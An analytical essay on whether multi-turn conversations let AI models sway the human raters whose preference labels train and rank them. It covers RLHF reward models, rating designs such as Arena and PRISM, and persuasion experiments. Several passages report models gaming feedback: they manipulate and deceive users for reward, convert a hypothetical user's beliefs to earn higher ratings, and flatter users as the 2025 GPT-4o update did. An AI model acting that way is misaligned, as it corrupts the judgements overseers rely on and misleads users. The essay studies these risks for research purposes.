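# Multi-turn preference data and the influence of conversation on human raters

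## How human choices train AI models, and why a conversation might distort them

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's choices. Someone reads two replies, or talks with a model for a while, and records which reply or which model was better. The company gathers many thousands of these records and adjusts the model to produce more of what people chose, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It often uses similar records to decide which version to release. In many cases the person judging has talked with the model for several turns, where a turn is one message from the person and the model's reply. Experiments on persuasion suggest that such a conversation can shift people's beliefs further than one written message can, so the model may already have influenced the people who judge it.

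A hypothetical case shows how a conversation could distort a rater's choice. A rater is a person, paid or volunteer, whose judgements a developer uses to train or rank models. This one is 52, lives in the United States, and asks a model whether to take $20,000 out of a traditional individual retirement account to pay off some loans. The model answers, fluently and without hedging, that savers over 50 can withdraw money without penalty. This is wrong, because US law adds a 10 per cent tax to most withdrawals before the age of 59½, which here means $2,000 on top of ordinary income tax. The rater does not know the rule, finds the answer reasonable and asks which loan to pay off first. In the third turn she asks for a timetable and has to pick the better of two replies shown side by side. One sets out a tidy schedule of penalty-free withdrawals. The other retracts the earlier statement, explains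 the 10 per cent tax and advises against most of the plan.

A tax adviser would pick the correction at once. But the rater has spent two turns planning around the false rule, so the reply that contradicts it is certainly unwelcome and may look mistaken to her. Or she may realise from the correction what she nearly did, and choose it with relief.

In the laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants trusted a language model advisor with an extroverted manner more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted advisor gave worse advice. They had not been told about the two personalities. The participants were not raters, and the result has more to do with the advisor's manner than with an error carried forward from an earlier turn.

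### From a choice to a reward

The rater's click creates a preference label, which records that a person judged one model reply, or one conversation, better than another. The label contains little else. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an account of Anthropic's early work on a chat assistant, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but then dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. The label also doesn't record the reason for a choice, so one based on knowledge looks the same in the data as one based on a false belief from two turns earlier.

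Training involves far more replies than people could ever read, so the labels first go into a reward model, a model trained on preference labels to predict which reply people will prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the common design: a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write d for the score of reply A minus the score of reply B. Then

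P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the correction in the opening case a score of 2 and the withdrawal schedule a score of 1, the formula predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose the correction. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts.

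To train the reward model, the developer infers scores from raters' choices. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the reply the rater chose. The training program adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty. In the example, a rater who picks the correction adds a penalty of 0.31. One who picks the schedule adds 1.31, and this label also changes the scores more because the model had given it a lower probability. Over many labels for similar pairs, the difference between the two scores settles near the value at which the formula matches the observed shares.

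If the earlier conversation changes some raters' minds, so that only 45 in 100 pick the correction, the fitted difference drops from 1 to the natural logarithm of 45/55, about −0.2. The schedule based on a false tax rule then scores higher than the correction.

In the last step, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using several reward signals at once in this loop, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. Researchers can also use raters' choices to rank finished models. Bai and colleagues had raters chat with two models at the same time, recorded which one they preferred at each turn, and converted the win rates into Elo scores, the rating scale used in chess. By their conversion, a difference of 1 in reward-model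 score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Human choices now supply only part of the training signal. Lambert describes RLHF alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and notes that many teams use judgements from AI models in place of human ones. But Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

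### What developers want a label to measure

A developer wants the label to track the quality of the reply. Bai and colleagues asked their raters to choose the "more helpful and honest" of two responses and told them that lying isn't helpful. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Lambert calls preference data a proxy signal and points out that the chosen reply only has to beat the alternative on the screen, so both may be wrong.

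Raters also often disagree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowd workers on about 63 per cent of comparisons. DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reported 67 per cent agreement on which of three replies was best, and added that labels with low agreement can still give meaningful results in aggregate. That is true of scattered errors, which tend to cancel out, but collecting more labels does not remove an error that most raters make in the same direction.

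Bai and colleagues found something similar in their reward models. They tested the models on a pair of replies about how US presidential elections work. In one, the assistant said it did not know and suggested a web search. The other was long and confident, but gave the total number of electors as 270, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward models scored the confident reply far higher. Bai and colleagues think this may be because Anthropic's researchers wrote that reply by hand, which made it unlike the model-written text in the training data. Still, the mistake is the same sort as the one in the opening case, and it occurred without a conversation.

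A label is also less useful if the model can change the person who gives it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses this mathematically by making the reward depend on the person's state of mind. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function R. The paper instead uses R_θ, where θ stands for everything in a person's head that affects the evaluation, including beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change θ. A system that maximises R_θ can then raise its reward either by acting better or by changing θ so that the same action earns more.

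Carroll and colleagues give a toy example in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 at first and at +100 once converted. If the system's reward is the sum of Bob's ratings at each moment, the first exposure lowers it by 100, the second brings it back to zero and the third makes it positive, so converting him is the best policy when the system plans over three or more steps. If Bob instead gives all the ratings in his final state of mind, converting him raises the reward from the first step. The researchers consider standard RLHF closer to this second case, since raters judge after the fact. They argue that, without precautions, training may lead a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

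They do not conclude that a model should avoid influencing people. An educational assistant that changed nobody's beliefs would be useless. The correction in the opening case is also an attempt to change the rater's mind, and that influence is good. Influence is harmful when it changes her later judgement without making it more accurate.

### The argument in five premises

Some developers use single-response labelling, in which raters judge replies to one prompt with nothing said before it. Multi-turn collection might bring back an advantage in persuasion that single-response labels avoid. The following list is a reconstruction of the argument for this worry, drawn from separate lines of work on persuasion, rating and training. No single researcher has defended it in this form. In the list, "history" means everything said in the conversation before the reply that the rater is judging.

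1. A conversation with a model changes people's beliefs more than a single message does.
2. Ordinary assistant conversations have this effect on raters, although nobody has told the model to persuade.
3. The change reaches the label, so that raters choose differently because of the history.
4. Training on these labels, or selecting models by them, rewards the model for the change it caused.
5. Single-response labels escape the problem.

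The conclusion requires all five premises, and any one could be false even if the other four are true. Much of the evidence comes from people who were not raters, so a finding may support a premise in general without showing that it holds for raters.

Premise 1 has direct experimental support. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how far people agreed with political statements before and after they talked with a model, and compared them with participants who read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model. Conversation moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than the message with GPT-4o (41 per cent more) and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5 (52 per cent more).

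But the researchers had instructed those models to persuade and had assigned each one a strategy. An assistant that answers a question about retirement savings has no such instruction, so premise 2 needs its own evidence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment that gives reason to doubt it. Participants received advice from a language model, from another person, or from no one before deciding on a donation, and the donations did not differ across the three conditions. One proposed explanation is that the model came to resemble the people it advised by accommodating their views, so its recommendations gave them little reason to change their minds. The same participants rated the more sycophantic advisors, both human and AI, as less manipulative. Donations are the result that matters for a study of behaviour, but a developer who trains on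 ratings would be using a measure on which more agreeable advisors did better.

Even if ordinary conversations do change what raters believe, the label may still be right, in which case premise 3 fails. The correction in the opening case includes an explanation, so a misled rater who reads it may drop her false belief before she chooses. Alternatively, the false belief may help both replies equally. If both had assumed penalty-free withdrawals, she could still have judged soundly which was clearer. Likewise, in the formula, adding the same amount to both scores leaves the predicted choice unchanged.

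Distorted labels don't necessarily distort the trained model either. A reward model pools many raters' judgments, and developers combine it with other signals. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted increasing shares of the labels used to train reward models. The models were fairly robust, since the reward signal halved only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were corrupted. But over the same range, scores on the standard accuracy test for reward models barely changed, so a developer relying on that test would have seen almost nothing wrong.

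The evidence that training can reward influence over the judge (premise 4) comes mostly from real or simulated users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in small-scale tests seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. User approval had misled the company both in training and in the decision to launch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, even when only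 2 per cent of the users were susceptible to manipulation. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the result shows what a model can learn from exploitable feedback, but not what a long conversation adds.

Premise 5 is less certain than it seems, because a persuasive reply can influence a label even without an earlier conversation, just as the false answer about electors influenced Anthropic's reward models. Wu also tested people by secretly swapping some of the choices they had made between unfamiliar texts, and 91 per cent of the swaps went unnoticed. If people hold their judgements that loosely, a single confident paragraph may be enough to influence them. It is also unclear whether the person who writes a prompt should label the replies, a question that Lambert traces to the researcher John Schulman and that applies to one-turn prompts too. If premise 5 is false, the worry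 about persuaded raters applies to nearly all preference labels, and the case against multi-turn collection depends on how much further influence a conversation adds.

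## What raters see before they judge

How much a conversation can affect a label depends on how much of it the rater has seen and whether they took part. Some developers have raters write the prompts and choose a reply at every step. Others show raters someone else's conversation and ask only about the last reply. These designs differ in who wrote the prompts, whether the options follow the same earlier conversation, whether raters judge a reply or a whole conversation, and when they judge it.

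A participant rater took part in the conversation she judges. An outside reader judges a conversation that someone else had.

| Design | Who writes the prompts | Do the options share a history? | What the rater judges | When she judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-response labelling | The rater, someone else or a model | There is no history | Replies to one prompt | After that prompt |
| Per-turn comparison | Usually the rater | Yes | Two or more replies | At every turn |
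| Parallel conversations | The rater | No, each model has its own | Two conversations, or their latest replies | Whenever she decides to vote |
| Whole-conversation rating | The rater, someone else or a model | No, each conversation stands alone | One or more complete conversations | After they end |
| Last-turn labelling by outside readers | Usually someone else | Yes | Two final replies | After the conversation has ended |

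The woman with the retirement account would face a different task in each row. In single-response labelling, she would judge only answers to her opening question. She could still prefer the false answer because it is fluent and welcome, but the retraction from turn three could not appear, since there would be nothing to retract. In a whole-conversation rating, she would give one score covering both the useful advice about loans and the false tax rule, so a developer could not tell which turn had earned it.

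### Choosing a reply at every turn

The opening case ends with the kind of choice that raters make at every turn in per-turn comparison. In the Anthropic procedure that Bai and colleagues describe, a crowdworker writes a message asking for help with any text-based task, such as editing a document or talking through a decision. She sees two replies, from the same model or from two different ones, and chooses one. The conversation continues from that reply, and she writes her next message. A typical conversation produces about four comparisons, so roughly three in four labels come from someone who has already chosen at least one reply earlier in the conversation.

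Anthropic collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with its first assistant. For another 52,000, a reward model screened the candidate replies, usually 16 at a time, before crowdworkers saw any. The last 22,000 came mostly from models that Anthropic had already trained on earlier labels. So in the two later sets, earlier raters' choices had helped shape the replies that crowdworkers saw.

Anthropic's researchers chose which crowdworkers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by their ability to spot errors. At one stage, about 20 people had produced some 80 per cent of the data. The researchers guessed that people who write well and hold interesting discussions also judge well. They expected little fact-checking, so a false statement from the first turn could easily survive to the end of the conversation.

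In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, Lambert explains how developers train on such a conversation. They commonly make each choice a separate example, treat all the earlier turns as part of the prompt, and train only on the reply that follows. If the saver picks the schedule of penalty-free withdrawals in turn three, her label credits the schedule but gives no direct credit to the false answer in turn one that made it look sensible. That answer would have its own label, given before she had any history with the model.

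DeepMind used a variant for Sparrow, the assistant in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. A model wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's. Raters read an unfinished dialogue and chose the best of several options for the next message, whether it was the user's or the assistant's. They were steering a conversation about someone else's question, and probably had less at stake than a person asking about her own savings. Sparrow could also search the web, and raters saw the retrieved passage beside the reply. A passage about the age of 59½ would settle the opening case quickly, if the model had searched for it.

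In a separate task, DeepMind gave each participant a rule, for example that Sparrow must not offer financial advice, and asked them to get the model to break it. The same participant then reported whether it had. This is a whole-conversation rating by a participant rater who was looking for faults from the start.

Academic researchers have collected per-turn judgements from a wider public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models, recorded in late 2023. In the opening turn, a participant rated replies from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, and at each later turn the participant rated two replies from that model. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns. Of the 27,172 turns in the dataset, 19,161 (71 per cent) came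 after the opening turn.

PRISM participants therefore compared different models only in the opening turn, before there was any conversation history. In later turns they compared two responses from the model they had already preferred, and Kirk and colleagues found that these were more alike and received closer scores than the opening responses. If the saver had rated the confident false answer highest, every later response would have come from the same model, and she would have seen a correction only if that model contradicted itself. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM data in experiments on fitting models to individual people.

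Whatever their beliefs, raters have little to choose between when all the replies are alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how alike replies usually are by drawing sets of four from current models in the ordinary way. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets included a reply that leaned towards traditional values. When they asked a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent. They used this approach to build Meta's Community Alignment, a multi-turn dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

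Varied replies make a rater more likely to see a dissenting one, although four replies can express different values and still state the same false tax rule. Community Alignment may also help researchers detect influence. In 44 per cent of its annotations, people explained their choice in their own words, which can reveal a false belief that a click would not. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, and at most one person in each group can have written the prompt.

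### Talking with two models at once

Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor holds parallel conversations with two anonymous models, each with its own history, and then votes. The site began collecting votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). In those early years, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor wrote a prompt, read two answers, continued the conversation if she liked, and pressed one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. She learned the models' names only after voting.

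This arrangement might have exposed the mistake in the opening case at once. If model A's answer described withdrawals as penalty-free and model B's mentioned a 10 per cent tax, the saver would read both before she had planned anything. She could vote immediately, or ask both models for a timetable and compare A's schedule with B's objections. Both models would have had the same number of turns to influence her. But if both made the same mistake, the second conversation would only reinforce it.

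Arena's current rules are similar up to the vote. The same two models answer any follow-up prompts until the visitor votes, and the site then draws new models for the next response (*How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). If the visitor continues the chat after voting, it may therefore contain earlier responses that the new models did not write. Only votes for anonymous models count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

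LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025, describes this handover. If one reply won, both new models received it as context. After a tie or a "both bad" verdict, each new model received the previous reply from its own side of the screen. Later votes in a session therefore often resemble per-turn comparison, because the visitor helped choose the history that both options share. According to the current FAQ, context may not carry over when a visitor switches between matchups.

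Most votes in 2025 followed a single turn. About 70 per cent were the first in their session, and on the site's new interface 17.76 per cent of first votes came after more than one turn. If that share holds for all first votes, about 58 per cent of votes had no earlier turns or votes in the session, 12 per cent were first votes after several turns with the same two models, and 30 per cent came later in a session. As a check on this estimate, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) filtered the site's public release of 135,634 votes and kept 65,636, or 48 per cent, that were first votes after a single turn, with a clear winner and texts below a length limit. The full share of first votes after a single turn must be higher, since the filter also removed ties and long texts.

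These proportions limit the worry considerably. For well over half of the votes, no earlier conversation could have influenced the visitor. Later in a session she does have a history, but the model that persuaded her is usually no longer in the comparison, so any benefit goes to whichever new model happens to match its answers. The worry applies most directly to the 12 per cent, and to later votes where the visitor again asks follow-up questions before choosing, because the models being judged wrote that history.

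Even if earlier turns affect only a small share of votes, they could change the order of the leading models. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 text models from 9,241,799 votes, and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was 7 points ahead of the next model. On the usual Elo scale, a 7-point lead means winning about 51 per cent of direct contests. If earlier turns affected one vote in eight and raised the runner-up's share of those votes by 8 percentage points, the lead would vanish. An effect of that size could not move a weak model to the top. Votes can also affect training, since Arena shares some feedback with developers to help them build better models, according to its *How It Works*.

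Some evidence suggests that conversation history affects votes. LMArena found that all the Gemini models did worse in later votes of a session than in first votes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline between the first and second vote was much smaller when it continued from another Gemini model's reply. Visitors may have grown used to one model's style, or the models may have written worse replies when continuing from another model's text. People who stay for a second vote may also ask different questions from those who leave, so the comparison cannot show that the conversation changed anyone's judgement.

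Checks on voters' attention would not catch this kind of influence. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day arena, held at a conference and online, where visitors could also ask follow-up questions. The organisers mixed in battles where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. A saver who had come to believe that withdrawals were penalty-free would also pass, because she would be reading carefully.

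### Judging a conversation that someone else had

According to Lambert, developers normally collect a label only on the last prompt of a conversation. Labelling every turn live requires the rater to be present and the conversation to continue while she works. With a recorded conversation, a developer can have someone else make the final choice.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA built from the user messages in real chats, taken from two public collections, ShareGPT and WildChat. NVIDIA wanted no text by ChatGPT in the dataset, even as context, so other models wrote replacements for the earlier assistant replies, and the annotators never saw the originals. Two different models wrote competing final replies, and the annotators judged only those.

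As a result, an outside reader may see a conversation that nobody had. Suppose the saver's chat were in one of these collections. She asked which loan to pay off first because the original model had told her she could withdraw the money freely. In the new version, another model answers her first question, perhaps correctly, and her next message appears to ignore its warning. The annotator could still be misled by the replacement text, but would not have planned their own finances around it.

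Wang and colleagues also made errors easier to notice than Anthropic had in 2022. Three to five people judged each pair, and each explained their judgement in a sentence or two. NVIDIA encouraged them to check claims on the web and forbade them to use language models. Annotators for science and mathematics questions needed a relevant degree. But the team also discarded pairs on which even the three closest judgements differed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. The team might therefore discard a pair if two annotators looked up the tax rule and two did not, but would keep a pair on which everyone made the same mistake.

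In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) built dialogues for assistants that handle both text and images, without any human users. They began with 15,604 questions and used AI agents to write the answers and follow-up questions, with each dialogue branching at every turn. Crowdworkers rated single turns on four qualities, including coherence with the context, and then whole conversations on five, including helpfulness and awareness of context. The dataset has 32,459 sets of these annotations.

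A rater working from this list would have to decide whether a retraction is coherent with the advice before it. Ratings of helpfulness over a whole conversation correlated closely with ratings of context awareness. A reply that contradicts earlier turns could therefore lose points even when it is right to do so, although a careful rater might consider it more aware of the context. Chen and colleagues also found that turn-level labels worked better than conversation-level ones for training models to predict human preferences, which gives developers a practical reason to collect judgements turn by turn.

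Arena also collects votes from people who didn't write the prompt, but only for some media. Its video arenas were the first where several people could vote on the same pair of results, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). The overall ranking used everyone's anonymous votes, and a separate category counted only votes from people who had written the prompt. Comparing the two could show whether prompt writers judge differently, but not how a long conversation affects their judgment.

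### How the method changes the verdict

These designs can also lead raters to different verdicts on the same models. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared several methods in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. Crowdworkers played a character, opened with "Hi!" and exchanged six messages each way with a chatbot. Some chose between two models' replies at every turn. Others talked with one model, marked each of its replies, and scored the model from 1 to 5 at the end. Another group read two finished conversations and picked the speaker they would prefer for a long conversation.

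The researchers compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three variants: one allowed to give very short replies, a much smaller one, and one not trained on dialogue. The table gives BlenderBot's win rate on the question of which model people preferred. For the methods that rate one model at a time, the researchers calculated how often BlenderBot's ratings would be higher than the other model's.

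| BlenderBot against | Choice at every turn | Reading two conversations | Marks for each reply | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller variant | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Variant without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Choosing at every turn worked best when one of the models was the variant without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suspect that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation than to someone reading all of it afterwards. Differences in length stood out when people saw both models side by side. The final scores best separated the large model from the small one, though no method did so very clearly. The figures for choices at every turn are based on which model won most turns in each conversation, and this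 widens the gaps. Counting each choice separately reduces the 93 per cent to 82.

A high figure means that a method clearly favoured the model the researchers expected to be better, not that its verdicts were accurate. If an engaging model built up goodwill over six turns, that would also produce clear verdicts. BlenderBot won more often in later turns than in the first one or two. This may be because greetings are hard to tell apart, but Smith and colleagues also suggest that earlier improvements accumulate and affect later decisions.

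Final scores depended more on workers' marks for later turns than for early ones, possibly because people remember recent messages best. The saver's rating of the whole conversation might therefore reflect the correction in turn three more than the false answer in turn one. But these were social chats with far weaker chatbots than today's, and they gave workers few factual claims to check.

### What developers do now

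Outsiders know little about how the leading companies collect labels today. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no developer has released an open model with all of its human preference data and an account of how they were gathered, partly because data vendors' standard terms often forbid buyers to publish the results. An older disclosure shows that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

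Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and companies also collect choices from the public. ChatGPT has shown some users two replies and asked them to pick one, and many applications put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. These users are participant raters, who often have an interest in the answer and may be many turns into a conversation. Some developers train on their clicks, while others only use them to compare models. People outside the companies don't know the balance between human and AI labels in the newest models, so they can't say how many labels come from people the model had already had a chance to influence.

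## Does a conversation persuade more than a single message?

The direct test of premise 1 is to have the same model argue for the same view in a text to read and in a conversation, and to compare how far people's opinions move. Any extra movement after the conversation is the conversational advantage. The largest experiments of this kind found an advantage of about three points on a 100-point scale, while two smaller studies found none. The participants were members of the public answering questions about policy, not raters judging the model's replies for training.

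### A 200-word message against a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three survey experiments run in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant answered three questions about a policy, for example whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food and fuel cost more. The average of the answers gave a score from 0 to 100. Most participants then discussed the policy with a language model instructed to persuade them. They had to complete at least two turns and could take up to ten, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they answered the same questions again. A control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or office work.

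In the first and third experiments, some participants read a single message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o wrote the messages for 1,503 people in the first experiment, and GPT-4.5 wrote them for 926 people in the third. The instructions asked for about 200 words. Compared with the control group, GPT-4o's messages raised agreement by 6.05 points and its conversations by 8.80. GPT-4.5's messages raised it by 6.9 points and its conversations by 10.5.

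Using a slightly different calculation, the researchers directly estimated the gap at 2.94 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 4.43) and 3.60 points (2.55 to 4.65). Chance is very unlikely to explain either result. The paper reports 41 per cent for GPT-4o, but this should be 48, because the paper gives the message's effect as 6.1 points.

A single message had 69 per cent of the conversation's effect for GPT-4o and 66 per cent for GPT-4.5. Someone who began at 50 would end up near 56 after a minute of reading and near 59 after nine minutes of talking. This weakens the argument against multi-turn collection, because if the same proportions held for raters, a developer who switched to single-response labelling would remove only about a third of the model's influence.

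The advantage also faded. A month later, the effects of GPT-4o's conversations and its message were nearly the same, at 3.17 and 3.00 points. But a rater usually chooses within minutes, so the immediate gap is the one that could affect a label.

The two formats differed in more than the chance to reply. The models in conversation followed one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random, whereas the static message was written without an assigned strategy. Some of the eight did better than a plain instruction to be persuasive and some did worse, so this may have slightly widened or narrowed the gap between the formats. Length is a bigger problem, because GPT-4.5 sent about seven messages in a typical conversation and GPT-4o about nine, and no group read a text of comparable length. The experiments therefore show that a seven-turn conversation persuades more than a 200-word message, but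 a 1,000-word text might have done as well.

### Two studies that found no advantage

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) predicted in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that conversations would persuade more than single messages, but found that they did not. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how schools handle controversial topics. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial view, using one of four formats: a general message, a message adapted to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn chat in which it argued its case directly, or a six-turn chat modelled on motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing.

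Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points compared with the control groups. Neither kind of chat was more persuasive than the general message. The motivational interview was often the weakest format and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration.

Argyle and colleagues calculated that their experiments could reliably detect differences between formats of more than about 1.5 points, so a fixed three-point advantage for conversation should have been detectable. Their result is good evidence against such an advantage, but much weaker evidence that conversation doesn't multiply a message's effect by about one and a half. Their general message moved people only about half as far as the British messages had, so a proportional advantage would have been only 1.2 to 2 points, close to the limit of what they could detect. The treatments were also brief, lasting from a few seconds to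 a few minutes, and the researchers warn that longer conversations might give different results.

Havin and Kleinman (2025) compared reading with chatting in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, a study run in Hebrew on the messaging app Telegram. They divided 200 people into four groups of 50 and asked everyone five yes-or-no questions about policy in Israel, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. One group discussed the questions with a GPT-4 bot, and another read a bot-written paragraph on each question. The other two groups chatted with a person or read paragraphs written by people. People changed 48 of 250 answers (19.2 per cent) after chatting with the bot and 46 of 250 (18.4 per cent) after reading the bot-written paragraphs.

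The study is too small to establish that conversations and single messages are equally persuasive, though the results look about equal. The margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points either way, and larger once we account for each person giving five of the answers. Conversation could have changed a quarter of the answers without producing a clear result. The paper also reports a Bayes factor of 13.41 as strong support for no difference, but labels it BF10, which normally denotes evidence for a difference, so the percentages are safer to rely on.

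The measure also counts every changed answer, including changes away from the bot's view. No control group answered twice without an intervention, so it is unclear how many answers would have changed anyway. Havin and Kleinman found that people tended to change an answer when they had disagreed with their partner at the start, and that this pattern was stronger in conversation. Conversation may therefore have steered people more than the totals suggest.

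| Study | Model | Topics | Sample | Conversation | Effect of message | Effect of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, first experiment | GPT-4o | 10 UK policies | 1,503 readers, 6,686 in conversation | About 7 turns, 9 minutes | 6.05 points | 8.80 points |
| The same paper, third experiment | GPT-4.5 | 697 UK policies | 926 readers, 2,625 in conversation | About 7 turns, 9 minutes | 6.9 points | 10.5 points |
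| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4 | Immigration, schools | 1,862 and 1,819 people, each in six groups | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | About 2.5 to 4 points | No better than the message |
| Havin and Kleinman | GPT-4 | Five Israeli policy questions | 50 readers, 50 in conversation | As long as people liked | 18.4% of answers changed | 19.2% of answers changed |

The British experiments deserve the most weight because they are much larger and got the same result with two models and two sets of topics. The other studies are largely consistent with them, but suggest that the advantage depends on what happens in the conversation and that a short chat may have little or none. Raters' conversations are often short, about three or four turns in both Anthropic's early data and PRISM. Three points is therefore probably too high an estimate of the advantage in an ordinary rating session, even if the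 model were trying to persuade.

### More information

The best-supported explanation for why conversations persuade more is that they usually contain more facts and arguments than a short message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies it compared, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The most persuasive strategy, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction to be persuasive.

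Extra turns did not by themselves make the model more persuasive. In a strategy called deep canvassing, the model first asked open questions and reflected people's views back to them, which led to longer conversations. In the third experiment, participants whose model had no prior information about them sent an average of 6.9 messages under deep canvassing, compared with 5.7 under the factual strategy. Yet deep canvassing persuaded people less than the plain instruction did.

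The American results fit this account. In the motivational interviews, the model offered no new information or arguments, and six turns had little effect. In the direct chats it did argue, but when Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument each participant received, the summaries from the chats and the single messages largely overlapped. With roughly the same content, the chats were no more persuasive than the single messages. The Israeli bot may have lost its advantage for a similar reason, since a second model condensed each of its chat messages before the participant saw it.

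Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, varied the amount of text directly. Their paper, which shares several authors with the British experiments, mainly compares how well models and people persuade. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies with either a model or a human. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had done about eight hours of paid research.

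A later experiment in the series slowed the model to the debaters' pace. Its messages averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds to arrive, whereas the unrestricted model wrote 294 words in under a second. The slower model was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, which made it about as persuasive as the debaters, who had since been coached. Conversations with the two versions were almost the same length, at 6.4 and 6.5 turns, but the slower model made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one.

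Since the number of turns barely changed, the lost points must have come from the amount of text or its speed. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the amount, particularly the number of claims, which predicted persuasion better than word count did. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the model down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, while their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only about half as much.

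But the slowed model still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, though it wrote only about 350 words over 6.4 turns. The unrestricted model wrote about 1,900 words and moved them by about 14 points. The experiment had no single-message group, and its models and instructions differed from those in the earlier experiments, so any comparison with the six or seven points from a 200-word message is loose. Still, 350 words spread over a conversation seem to have persuaded people more than their length would suggest.

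Two rough calculations give different answers about whether extra information could account for the whole conversational advantage. In the first, each claim adds 0.30 points, so GPT-4o's advantage of 2.94 points would require about ten more claims in the conversation than in the static message. Conversations in the British experiments averaged only 5.6 claims. If GPT-4o's were typical, information could explain little more than half of the gap, even if the static message had contained no claims.

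The 2026 results suggest that early claims persuade more than later ones. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, a conversation would need only two or three times as many claims as the message to produce the entire advantage, and seven turns could easily supply them. To tell which calculation is more accurate, someone would have to count the claims in the static messages too.

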